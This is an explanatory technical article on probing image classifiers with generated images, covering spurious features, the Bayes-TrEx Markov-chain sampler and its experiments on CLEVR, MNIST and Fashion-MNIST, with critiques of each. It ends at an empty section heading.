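# Generated Images as Probes of Image Classifier Failures

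## What a generated example can show that a test set cannot

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "hummingbird" or "fountain". Developers train it on labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures not used in training. A high score is good evidence that the classifier will do well on similar pictures, but much weaker evidence about which cues it uses. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found photographs of bird feeders, containing no hummingbirds, that four classifiers trained on the photograph collection ImageNet all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these photographs show bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" although "bee" was one of the classes.

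A fault like this can stay hidden until someone happens to collect the right picture, but researchers can also make the picture themselves. A generated example is an image that comes from a renderer, a generative model or an optimisation instead of a dataset. Researchers generate it so that the classifier under test (the trained classifier whose behaviour they are inspecting) shows a behaviour they chose beforehand, such as a confident mistake, and then they ask what in the image caused it. The example shows that a particular error is possible, and sometimes why, but it does not show how often the classifier errs, which a test set can estimate for pictures like those it contains.

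### From pixels to prediction confidence

Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network takes in the pixel values as numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer but one yields a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on (2,048 of them in the network that Neuhaus and colleagues used for their search). For each class the final layer then computes a weighted sum, the logit:

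logit = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b

The weights w and the constant b differ from class to class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total over all classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Prediction confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, and the class with the highest confidence is the prediction. The term can be misleading, because a network can be wrong on most of the predictions it makes with 99 per cent confidence.

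This arithmetic already suggests how a feeder can produce a hummingbird. If some features respond to feeders and carry positive weights for "hummingbird", a feeder pushes up the hummingbird logit whether or not a bird is there. The probabilities also have to sum to one over the listed classes, and the usual ImageNet list has no class for bird feeders. So a photograph of a feeder alone has no right answer, and a sensible classifier would spread its probability thinly over many classes. The fault lies in the high confidence. (With bees on the feeder there is a right answer, and the classifier misses it.)

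### Why test accuracy can hide a wrong cue

Test pictures usually come from the same places as training pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and how people labelled each with one of 1,000 object categories. An empty feeder is not one of those categories, so the dataset would contain few pictures of one.

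The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 photographs:

| | Feeder in the picture | No feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird in the picture | 30 | 70 |
| No hummingbird | 1 | 899 |

A classifier that recognises the bird and ignores the feeder gets all 1,000 test images right. A second classifier, which predicts "hummingbird" whenever either a bird or a feeder is present, gets 999 right. Developers would ignore a gap of 0.1 percentage points. But on a garden camera that points at a feeder, where 950 frames in 1,000 have no bird, the second classifier is wrong 950 times. On the test set, a classifier that used the feeder alone would make the second classifier's one error and also miss 70 birds. Its score would be 92.9 per cent, which a developer might well notice. A wrong cue is therefore harder to detect from test accuracy when the classifier also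 uses the right one.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature correlated with a class when it occurs frequently with the class object but can also occur without it. In the table, this means that neither cell of the feeder column is empty in the world at large, though the lower cell may well be zero in a dataset. The feature is spurious if the classifier uses it to predict the class even though it is not part of the class. It is a harmful spurious feature if it triggers the prediction by itself, with the class object absent. The distinction between spurious and harmful spurious features matters because people use context too. If a feeder raises the classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.97 when a hummingbird is hovering at it, but leaves the confidence near zero when there is no bird, the feature is spurious but does little damage.

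Neuhaus and colleagues describe two forms of the harm. In a spurious class extension, the classifier assigns a class to pictures that don't belong to it, as with the empty feeder. In a spurious shared feature, two classes share a feature that appears more often with one of them in training. For example, water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the classifier labels fountains as fireboats. This second error lowers test accuracy somewhat because the test set includes fountains, whereas a class extension may not lower it at all.

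In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge added a task in which the program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that this was meant to test whether algorithms learn the look of the object itself and not its surroundings. The task is a stricter test, but every picture in it still contains the object. Like the classification task, it therefore can't show how a classifier responds to the surroundings alone.

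Test sets also yield too few failures of any kind. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, and the lowest error rate listed in *THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) is 0.23 per cent, or 23 images. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran their own classifier on the same test images and found only 12 for which it gave two digits between 40 and 60 per cent confidence each. On 84 images, the classifier's prediction differed from the label with at least 85 per cent confidence, but relabelling by hand showed that 60 of those labels were wrong. That left 24 genuine high-confidence mistakes to study.

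### The datasets, and who knows how their images arise

Seven datasets supply most of the material for this kind of work.

| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Rendered scenes of simple solids | 224 × 224 after resizing for the first models | No fixed list; 3 to 10 objects per scene, each with a shape, size, material and colour |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 |
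| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 |
| SVHN | House-number digits, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces, colour | 178 × 218 | 40 yes/no attributes |
| ImageNet | Web photographs, colour | Varied; often resized to 224 × 224 | 1,000 |

"ImageNet" here means the challenge subset, which has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

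CLEVR differs from the others because its generating process is known exactly. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, wrote a program that randomly generates descriptions of scenes with three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, placed at random. Blender, a rendering program, then turns the description into a picture, with small random shifts of the lights and camera. The description lists every object, so nobody has to look at the picture to know what is in it. The experimenter also controls which properties occur together. The project's web page, *CLEVR* (2017), offers a version in which training cubes are only grey, blue, brown or yellow and training cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan, and test scenes that swap the two palettes.

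Nobody can write such a program for the other six. About 250 people wrote the digits in MNIST's training set, and no formula describes their handwriting. The only way to get new images of the same kind is to train a generator on the old ones, and that generator is likely to leave out whatever the dataset's makers left out. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) used pictures from the online shop Zalando but excluded white products, which have too little contrast with the background, so a generator trained on the dataset has no white shirts to learn from. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky notes that neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks, so a generated vehicle that looks like a pickup has no correct label. CelebA has no exclusive classes. Each of the 202,599 faces in MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* has 40 separate yes/no labels.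 The list in the catalogue of the software library TensorFlow includes "Eyeglasses" and "Smiling", but also "Attractive", which people are unlikely to agree on.

The classifiers in these studies are mostly research models with a fixed class list, trained on one of the seven datasets. Vision-language models, which developers train on images and text together, now also do a good deal of image classification in practice, and we don't yet know how far the findings apply to them. Neuhaus and colleagues provide a little evidence. They tested classifiers built on CLIP, an early vision-language model, and found that these depended on spurious features about as much as classifiers first trained on the larger ImageNet.

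### Three kinds of learned generator

Commonly used learned generators all start from a latent vector, a list of numbers that they turn into an image. They differ in how training links the numbers to images.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a mean and a spread for each latent number, the training program draws a latent vector at random from the distribution these define, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that vector. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's latent vectors depart from a standard normal distribution. This second term lets anyone draw a new vector from the normal distribution and decode it into a plausible image, and a small change in the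 latent numbers usually makes a small change in the image. It also makes the images blurrier.

A generative adversarial network also has two networks, but they compete. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. Both improve until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably. The resulting images are sharper than an autoencoder's. Booth and colleagues compared the two types on MNIST using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones (lower is better). Their autoencoder scored 72.33 and their adversarial network 11.83. However, adversarial training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator makes only a few kinds of image. A probe that searches the generator's images cannot find failures on the kinds it never makes.

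To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to images step by step until almost nothing else remains, and the model learns to undo the steps. It can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. In systems such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides this process, so a user can ask for a picture of a pizza. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used all three types of generator to test classifiers in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Generating a digit took 0.7 milliseconds with their adversarial network and 961 milliseconds with their diffusion model, or about seven seconds against two hours and forty minutes for 10,000 images. They lacked the resources to train Stable Diffusion from scratch, so they adapted a version that others had trained on a much broader range of pictures. Such a model can draw things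 that the classifier's training set never contained, which widens the range of test pictures but also makes an error harder to interpret.

### The five parts of a probe

A probe needs a source of images, a target behaviour, a search procedure, a check that the image is valid and correctly labelled, and an inference from the image to a cause. An experiment by Booth and colleagues on a CLEVR classifier has a simple form of each. Their source was the CLEVR renderer, and their target was high confidence that a scene contained exactly one sphere when it contained none. They searched randomly through scene descriptions, favouring those that brought the classifier closer to the target, and found a scene of cubes and cylinders for which the confidence was 97.1 per cent. The scene description served as the check. To find the cause, they computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most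 to the prediction, and it highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed the cylinder and rendered the scene again, the confidence fell to 0.1 per cent.

Every step is harder with photographs. The generated examples come from a probing distribution, which is defined by the source and may differ from the distribution on which the classifier trained. If the generator's pictures look odd in some general way, the classifier may fail because of that oddness. The search can also find no bad examples, which proves little. Booth and colleagues warn that users of their method might trust a classifier too much merely because the method found none.

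When there is no scene description to consult, people have to check whether each generated image is valid and whether it preserves its label. A valid image is one that belongs to the classifier's task, for instance one that people recognise as a handwritten digit. Label preservation means that the image still shows the class it was meant to show. If a generator is meant to produce a 9 but produces a clear 4, the image is valid, but a classifier that reads it as a 4 is correct. In Maryam and colleagues' tests, fewer than half of the misclassified digits from the diffusion model passed as digits at all. Netzer, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* that people read 98 per cent of SVHN's real test digits correctly, so some apparent classifier failures on generated images of this kind will be the assessor's mistakes.

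It is easiest to claim too much when inferring a cause. Removing the red cylinder is an intervention, and it shows that the classifier's prediction of "sphere" depended on that object in that scene. It does not show whether the cylinder's colour, small size or position was responsible. Testing that would require rendering the cylinder again in blue, then larger, then further to the left, and checking the classifier's confidence each time.

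## Sampling images that produce a chosen prediction confidence

Booth and colleagues found the scene with the red cylinder using Bayes-TrEx, a method that samples images that are likely under a probing distribution and that a classifier labels with a chosen confidence. The user supplies the distribution and sets the confidence, for instance 100 per cent for "exactly one sphere" or 50 per cent each for the digits 1 and 7.

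The images have to be likely because unlikely ones with any given confidence are too easy to find. All the images that receive the same confidence form a level set. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) follows the level sets of common vision models from a picture of one class towards a picture of another, moving only in directions that leave the confidence unchanged. These paths reach pictures of arbitrary other classes while the classifier stays confident of the original one. An image picked from a level set without regard to how likely it is is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier will behave in use.

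### Widening the target

Write f(x) for the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to image x, and **p** for the list the user wants. Bayes-TrEx aims to sample from

p(x | f(x) = **p**) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = **p** | x)

The posterior is proportional (∝) to the product of the prior and the likelihood. The prior, p(x), is how likely the image is under the probing distribution. The likelihood is positive if the classifier gives exactly the target confidence and zero otherwise.

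Nobody can sample from this posterior directly. Confidence varies continuously, so images with a confidence of exactly 0.5 take up almost no volume in the space of all images, and a program that tries images at random will practically never find one. The posterior is zero for every other image, so an image with confidence 0.499 scores no better than one with confidence 0.001, and the program can't use the scores to move closer to 0.5.

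Booth and colleagues repair this by adding Gaussian noise to the classifier's output. For each class i they define a noisy reading uᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean f(x)ᵢ and standard deviation σ, and they ask for images whose noisy reading equals the target. Any image could now have produced the target reading, but images with the wrong confidence are much less likely to have done so. For a single class, the likelihood is proportional to

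exp(−(target − confidence)² / 2σ²)

They set σ to 0.05 in all their experiments. With a target confidence of 1, an image with confidence 0.9 misses by 0.1, so its weight is exp(−0.01/0.005) = exp(−2).

| Confidence in the class | Weight, relative to a perfect match | How many times likelier the image must be under the prior to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 | 1.6 |
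| 0.9 | exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²² | about 5 × 10²¹ |

The last column shows how the prior trades off against the target. Suppose the probing distribution yields images with confidence 0.9 ten times as often as images with confidence 1. The sampler should then return about 1.35 images with confidence 0.9 for each one with confidence 1, because 10 × 0.135 = 1.35. It will almost never return an image with confidence 0.5 when perfect matches are available. But the weights are only relative, so if the generator makes nothing that scores higher, the sampler will return images near 0.5. Something like this happened when Booth and colleagues sampled CLEVR scenes that contained no cylinders, with high confidence in two cylinders as the target. The average confidence was 0.545. So the user always has to check the confidence of the returned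 images.

A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the target but makes them harder to find, and a larger one brings them closer to ordinary draws from the probing distribution. How strict a given σ is also depends on the target and the generator. Perhaps a tenth of the digits from an ordinary generator are confident 4s, but a generator trained without 4s will make very few images near that target. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), a later method for finding situations in which a robot behaves in a chosen way, lets the user set a share α instead. It then picks σ so that a window of √3·σ on either side of the target contains that share of the robot's ordinary behaviour. For σ = 0.05 and a target confidence of 1, the window would start at about 0.91.

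### Simpler targets, and latent vectors in place of pixels

The noisy reading has one number per class, which becomes unwieldy with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For the most useful questions one or two numbers are enough. To find images on which the classifier is certain of class i, Booth and colleagues keep only the confidence in i:

u ~ N(f(x)ᵢ, σ²), with target u = 1

Here N(m, s²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If class i has all the probability, the other classes must have none, so there is no need to check them. For images on which the classifier is torn between i and j, they use two readings:

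u₁ ~ N(|f(x)ᵢ − f(x)ⱼ|, σ₁²), with target u₁ = 0

u₂ ~ N(min(f(x)ᵢ, f(x)ⱼ) − max f(x)ₖ, σ₂²), with target u₂ = 0.5, where k runs over all the other classes

The target for u₁ makes the two confidences equal, and the target for u₂ keeps both well above the confidence in any other class. Together, the targets give less weight to an image with one strong rival class than to an image with many weak ones. If the classifier assigns an image 0.45 for 1, 0.45 for 7 and the remaining 0.10 for 9, then u₂ is centred on 0.35 and the weight is exp(−4.5), about 0.01. If the 0.10 is spread evenly over the other eight digits, the weight is about 0.46.

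The remaining difficulty is the prior p(x), because handwriting follows no known formula. Bayes-TrEx avoids needing one by sampling latent vectors instead of images. If a generator g turns a latent vector z into the image x = g(z), the distribution to sample is

p(z | u = u*) ∝ p(z) · p(u = u* | z)

where u* is the target reading. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, z is a list of five numbers, against 784 pixels, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution, which is easy to compute. For CLEVR, z is the scene description. The images that come out have the right distribution even if the generator cannot be run backwards, as Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling*, prove for generators in general.

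The trade-off can be measured in squared length, because the density of a standard normal vector is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A vector with a squared length of 3 and a confidence of 0.9 therefore has the same posterior density as one with a squared length of 7 and a confidence of 1. In five dimensions the average squared length is 5, so neither image would be unusual for the generator.

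### Drawing the samples with a Markov chain

The height of this posterior at any one latent vector is easy to compute, up to a constant. Drawing samples from it is harder because the constant depends on all latent vectors at once. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the constant by walking through the latent space, with each step depending only on the current position. The rules of the walk ensure that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Searching is less ambitious than sampling. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), for example, searches for inputs with nearly equal class probabilities, regardless of how typical they are of the generator.

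For CLEVR, Booth and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis, the simplest version:

1. Start from a random scene description.
2. Propose a small change. Positions shift by a Gaussian amount, and properties such as colour usually stay the same but sometimes switch.
3. Render the new scene, run the classifier and compute the new posterior divided by the old one.
4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the new scene. If it is below 1, move with that probability and otherwise stay.
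5. Record the current scene, even if it is the same as before, and return to step 2.

Suppose the current scene has confidence 0.9, the target is 1, and the proposed scene is equally likely under the prior but has confidence 0.8. The ratio is exp(−8)/exp(−2), or exp(−6), so the program accepts such a move about once in 400 tries. It always accepts the reverse move. Without occasional moves to worse scenes, the walk would climb to the nearest good scene and stay there. The full RoCUS procedure from Zhou and colleagues also corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. The user can discard the early samples, which still depend on the starting point, and then keep, for example, only every tenth sample so that consecutive samples are less alike.

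Random proposals work badly when z has many entries. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that large steps nearly always leave the region where most of the probability lies, so the program rejects them, while small steps make little progress. Even if the program accepts every step, a random walk needs about 100 steps to end up ten step-lengths from its start.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant points that are still probable. The program simulates a ball rolling over the posterior turned upside down, so that probable latent vectors lie in valleys. The ball starts at the current vector with a push in a random direction, and the point where it ends up is the next proposal. An acceptance step corrects for errors in the computed path. *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (2018) attributes the gain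 over a random walk to momentum, which carries the chain further in one direction before it turns.

Booth and colleagues used this method for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in a variant called the No-U-Turn sampler that automatically sets how long the ball rolls. The sampler requires the derivative of the confidence, the rate at which it changes with each latent number, which can be calculated when both the generator and the classifier are neural networks. CLEVR's rendering program doesn't provide this derivative, so the CLEVR experiments had to use the random walk.

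On MNIST, the samples came close to their targets. When the target was certainty in a single digit, average confidence was 0.998 or 0.999 for each of the ten digits. When the target was confidence split between 1 and 7, the average was 0.49 for each. Samples matched their targets less reliably on CLEVR, where confidence for scenes meant to contain two blue spheres averaged 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.25. These figures show that the sampler reached the widened level set, but not that it explored all of it, since two thousand copies of the same digit would score just as well.

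### Checking the sampler with a deliberately ambiguous classifier

With a variational autoencoder as the generator, Booth and colleagues found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. With a generative adversarial network, which makes sharper digits, they rarely found any. Either the adversarial network's latent space was too difficult for the Markov chain to explore, which would be a fault in the probe, or the classifier was rarely uncertain about sharp digits, which would be a finding about the classifier.

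To decide between them, they trained another classifier to be ambiguous. Given a picture of a 0, it had to assign 0.5 to "0" and 0.5 to "1". Given a 1, it had to split between "1" and "2", and so on up to 9, which it had to split between "9" and "0". They kept the same adversarial network and sampled ambiguous images again. Sampling succeeded for all ten pairs, and they concluded that the original classifier rarely makes ambiguous predictions on sharp, realistic digits.

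The check shows that the sampler can work with this generator and can handle a two-way target, but it was an easy check. For the modified classifier, every ordinary 0 meets the target of being ambiguous between 0 and 1, and about one generated digit in ten is a 0. For a normal classifier, the images that meet the target would lie in a thin strip of the latent space between the 0s and the 1s, which a chain could miss even though it easily finds a region covering a tenth of the space. A stricter check would make the classifier ambiguous only on something rare, such as 7s with a crossbar. Booth and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but their experiment supports it less firmly than they suggest.

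*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method, which used a different kind of noise, based on the Dirichlet distribution, with the same two types of generator. The adversarial network yielded fewer than ten distinct latent vectors. For digits ambiguous between 8 and 9, the confidences deviated from the target by 7.66 percentage points per class with the autoencoder and 5.31 with the adversarial network. This match is looser than it looks, because even a plain 8 that the classifier recognised with certainty would deviate by only 10.8 points, since eight of the ten classes are close to zero in both cases.

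### Cost and coverage

Each step took 3.75 seconds for CLEVR, 1.18 for MNIST and 1.96 for Fashion-MNIST on a single consumer graphics card. Booth and colleagues stopped after 500 samples for CLEVR, about 31 minutes, and after 2,000 for the other two, about 39 and 65 minutes. One CLEVR target, five cubes, needed 1,500 samples. They chose these numbers based on what seemed to work and how much computation they could do. Known tests of whether a chain has run long enough require either a trusted sampler for comparison or a posterior with a simple shape, and Booth and colleagues had neither.

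A Markov chain may not be needed for digits. Maryam and colleagues' adversarial network made a digit in 0.7 milliseconds, so a program could generate roughly 1,700 digits in the time of one step of the chain on MNIST and keep those with the right confidence. The hardware differed, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that the chain is faster only for behaviour rarer than about one image in 1,700. Images ambiguous between a particular pair of digits are probably that rare, since only 12 of MNIST's 10,000 test images were ambiguous between any two digits. The case for a chain is clearer in CLEVR, where every new scene needs a slow rendering whether the program picks it at random or uses the chain.

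Coverage is a harder problem than computing time. If the images with the target confidence form several separate groups in the latent space, the chain may stay in one group for its whole run, and nothing in the output will show that the others exist. Booth and colleagues leave estimating coverage to future work. They also call sampling in high-dimensional latent spaces an open problem and restrict the method to low-dimensional ones. A generator with only five latent numbers can vary its images in only a few independent ways, and a longer run cannot produce images that the generator is unable to make.

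Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate how many images produce each output of a two-class classifier in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*. Their method comes from physics, where the same calculation counts the states of a system at each energy. The program keeps a running estimate of how common each output value is and favours moves towards images with rarer outputs, until it has visited all the values about equally often. The final estimates give the relative number of images at each output. They almost exactly matched a complete count for black-and-white images of 5 × 5 pixels, of which there are only 2²⁵ (about 34 million).

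But they count all possible pixel images, without a generator to favour realistic ones. For a network that told 0s from 1s with 97.8 per cent accuracy, they inspected hundreds of sampled images and found no recognisable digits, even among images whose outputs were typical of real digits. This is strong evidence for using a prior that favours realistic images. The calculation is also slow and had not converged for ResNet-18, a larger standard network. Running the same count over a generator's latent vectors would come closer to the coverage estimate that Bayes-TrEx lacks.

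Researchers can measure a sampler's coverage directly when they have a reference set of true failures, which nobody has for photographs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares two samplers with failures collected by plain random simulation. A diffusion model scored 0.43 for coverage. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, scored 0.24 and produced too few failures of some kinds and too many of others.

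### Replacing the chain with a trained diffusion model

Venkatraman and colleagues come closest to removing the limit on dimensions. Their target has the same form as Bayes-TrEx's, a prior over latent vectors multiplied by a score for the resulting image. They train a diffusion model to produce latent vectors with probability proportional to this product, instead of running a chain. Training takes a lot of compute, about five hours on an A100 data-centre card for their CIFAR-10 experiments, but each new sample then takes little. The method needs no derivatives of the classifier or the generator, so in principle it could work with a renderer.

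They compared this sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using an adversarial network and a flow model, which turns noise made up of 3,072 numbers into an image by moving it along a learned path. The averages below cover all ten classes. Higher log confidence is better, as is a lower Fréchet distance to real images of the class.

| Sampler | Adversarial network: log confidence | Adversarial network: distance | Flow model: log confidence | Flow model: distance |
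|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | −5.37 | 97.14 | −5.88 | 84.79 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | −3.26 | 75.33 | −2.80 | 46.69 |
| Trained diffusion sampler | −3.84 | 68.12 | −3.35 | 34.28 |

The trained sampler's images were closer to real ones. The chain's images satisfied the classifier better, but neither set satisfied it well. A classifier that gave every class 10 per cent would score −2.30, better than any figure in the table. A few images with tiny confidences can greatly lower an average of logarithms, so many of the samples may have been fine, but the results are still far below the 0.998 that Booth and colleagues reached on MNIST.

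One reason may be the score, which was the classifier's confidence. An image with confidence 0.5 then gets half the weight of one with confidence 1, whereas Bayes-TrEx would give it exp(−50) times that weight. Venkatraman and colleagues' method accepts any positive score, so a user could substitute the Gaussian weight and target a confidence of 0.5 or 0.8, but they did not test this. They did train samplers for Stable Diffusion 3, whose noise input has 65,536 numbers, although the score there was how well an image matched its caption. On a face generator, their samples were less varied than the chain's, so the trained sampler does not solve the coverage problem either.

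Other recent work adjusts an image while a diffusion model is generating it. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) pushes each denoising step towards images on which the classifier is uncertain, to make training data at the scale of ImageNet. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which cannot specify a particular confidence because an even split between two classes has nearly the same entropy as 77 per cent for one class and 11.5 per cent for each of two others. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes towards images that the classifier gets wrong, and warns that the image may stop showing the intended class. Both methods estimate the finished image from a half-formed one at every step, and neither has an acceptance step to correct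 the resulting errors.

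## What sampled images revealed on CLEVR, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Sampled images reveal different things about a classifier depending on how the probing distribution relates to the classifier's training images. Booth and colleagues tried four relations, which they call equal, narrower, overlapping and disjoint.

| Relation to the training distribution | Classifier under test | Source of images | Meaning of a confident prediction of class i |
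|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | CLEVR, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, all classes | Renderer, or a generator trained on all classes | Usually a correct prediction |
| Narrower | The same | Renderer without shape i, or an adversarial network trained without class i | An error, unless the image looks like class i after all |
| Overlapping | CLEVR | Renderer with cones in place of shape i | An error, probably caused by a cone |
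| Disjoint, new classes | MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, five classes only | Adversarial network trained on the other five | No class is right, so the high confidence is the fault |
| Disjoint, new style | Digits, trained on SVHN's house numbers | Adversarial network trained on MNIST | Right or wrong, so a person has to look |

The CLEVR classifier was a pre-trained model released by the dataset's makers, and it is only about 60 per cent accurate. The other classifiers were trained for the study.

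### Equal distributions: images between two classes

When the generator and classifier were trained on the same classes, an image that the classifier confidently labels a 4 normally looks like a 4, and Booth and colleagues used such samples only to check that the sampler worked. Ambiguous images are more informative. Using an autoencoder as the generator, they found images for which the classifier's confidence was split evenly between two classes for most pairs of digits and for 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes. They found none for 0 and 7, which look very different. When they asked for digits with equal confidence in all ten classes, the sampler produced blurs.

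The ambiguous images that a person can easily read deserve the most attention. If a legible 8 gets 0.5 for "8" and 0.5 for "9", the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, although an even split is right for an image that nobody can read.

Booth and colleagues also moved the target from certainty in 8 to certainty in 9 in steps of 0.1. The lower loop gradually shrinks to a stroke. That loop is the main difference between the two digits, so the classifier seems to use the right part of the shape. Most of the images between T-shirt and trousers have short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. The legs appear even in images that the classifier labels "T-shirt" with a confidence of 0.9. Booth and colleagues conclude that legs matter for "trousers", and that sleeves and a wide top matter for "T-shirt".

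This is plausible but weaker than it looks, because each image is a separate draw, not an edited copy of the previous one. The garments may differ in width or brightness as well as in their legs. Erasing the legs from one of the 0.9 images and reclassifying it would show whether they accounted for the missing 0.1.

On CLEVR the sampler found no ambiguous scenes. The classifier is wrong about 40 per cent of the time, so Booth and colleagues suggest that this result reflects overconfidence rather than high accuracy. They also cite earlier work that observed the same thing in similar settings. They are probably right, although a poor search would produce the same result, and their check with a deliberately ambiguous classifier covered only the digits.

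### A class missing from the generator

For the narrower distributions, Booth and colleagues removed a class from the source of images but left the classifier unchanged. In one CLEVR test, they left out cubes and sampled scenes that the classifier was confident contained exactly one cube. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained a generative adversarial network on every class but one. Any confident prediction of the missing class should be an error.

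The method found many such errors with very high confidence. Average confidence was 0.98 for samples wrongly classified as 8 and 0.97 for those wrongly classified as bags. The images the classifier labelled 0 were 6s, those it labelled 1 were thin 8s, and those it labelled 2 were 0s. It also labelled some styles of 6 and 9 as 4. Among clothes, most errors were between similar classes such as sneakers and ankle boots, but the classifier also labelled chunky shoes as bags, which is harder to explain.

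The number of images doesn't measure how common these errors are, because the sampler keeps returning thin 8s for as long as it runs. Estimating a rate would require drawing 8s from the generator without any target and counting how many the classifier labels as 1.

A second problem is that an image from a generator trained without 4s can still look like a 4. This can happen in several ways:

- Some 4s may have stayed in the training data under another label. Booth and colleagues removed classes by label, and *Confident Learning* (2019) found clear label errors in MNIST's training set, which most researchers had assumed to be free of them.
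- Handwritten classes overlap. A 9 whose loop doesn't quite close is a 4 to many readers, whatever the writer intended.
- Generators combine parts. *Digits that are not* (2016) describes an autoencoder trained on MNIST that started from a random image and reconstructed its own output over and over. It settled on symbols that were new but made of familiar strokes. A network that has learned the strokes of 7s, 9s and 1s has all the parts of a 4.

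This problem also arises in *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), which trains a separate generator for each digit and classifies an image by how well each generator can reproduce it. The method works only if the generator for 9s can't also produce 4s, and the paper suggests training generators to avoid producing other classes.

Such images may be very rare among a generator's ordinary output, but the sampler selects for them. Suppose that a generator trained without 4s produces a clear 4 once in 1,000 images, and that the classifier recognises all of these with high confidence but also confidently misclassifies one in 1,000 of the other images as a 4. Half of the "errors" that the sampler returns will then be correct classifications. The error count is least reliable for the best classifiers. If the classifier misclassified only one in 10,000 of the other images, ten out of every eleven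 returned images would be correctly classified.

This probably did not affect most of Booth and colleagues' digits, since they could see that the supposed 0s were 6s. The 4s are more doubtful. They remark that a person might make the same mistakes, and if so, it is unclear whether the classifier was wrong. CLEVR avoids the problem because the scene description lists every object.

### From a saliency map to a removal test

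Booth and colleagues looked for the cause of a wrong CLEVR prediction, first with a saliency map and then by removing an object.

The saliency map, SmoothGrad, measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would change the prediction, averaged over several copies of the image with random noise added. If the map is bright over one object, that object may be responsible for the prediction. But removing a whole object is a large change, so the map only suggests that the classifier's confidence will collapse without it. Rendering the scene again without the object tests this.

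In the scene without spheres described earlier, the classifier's confidence in "one sphere" fell to almost zero without the small red cylinder. In another scene, which contained no cubes, the classifier was 93.5 per cent confident that there was exactly one. The map highlighted a shiny red cylinder at the front, and without it the confidence fell to 29.0 per cent.

The second result is harder to interpret. Another object may also have pushed the classifier towards "one cube", or the classifier may give that answer a probability of around 29 per cent in many scenes without cubes. Running it on random cube-free scenes would show which. Removing an object at the front also removes its shadow and reveals anything behind it. Replacing the object with a different one of the same size would be a good control.

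Another control is to remove each of the other objects in turn. If the confidence collapses whichever object is removed, then removing the cylinder has no special effect. At the sampler's speed, this would take about 23 seconds for a scene with six objects. With so few objects, the saliency map is hardly necessary, because the experimenter can try them all.

### Shape confusions and spurious features

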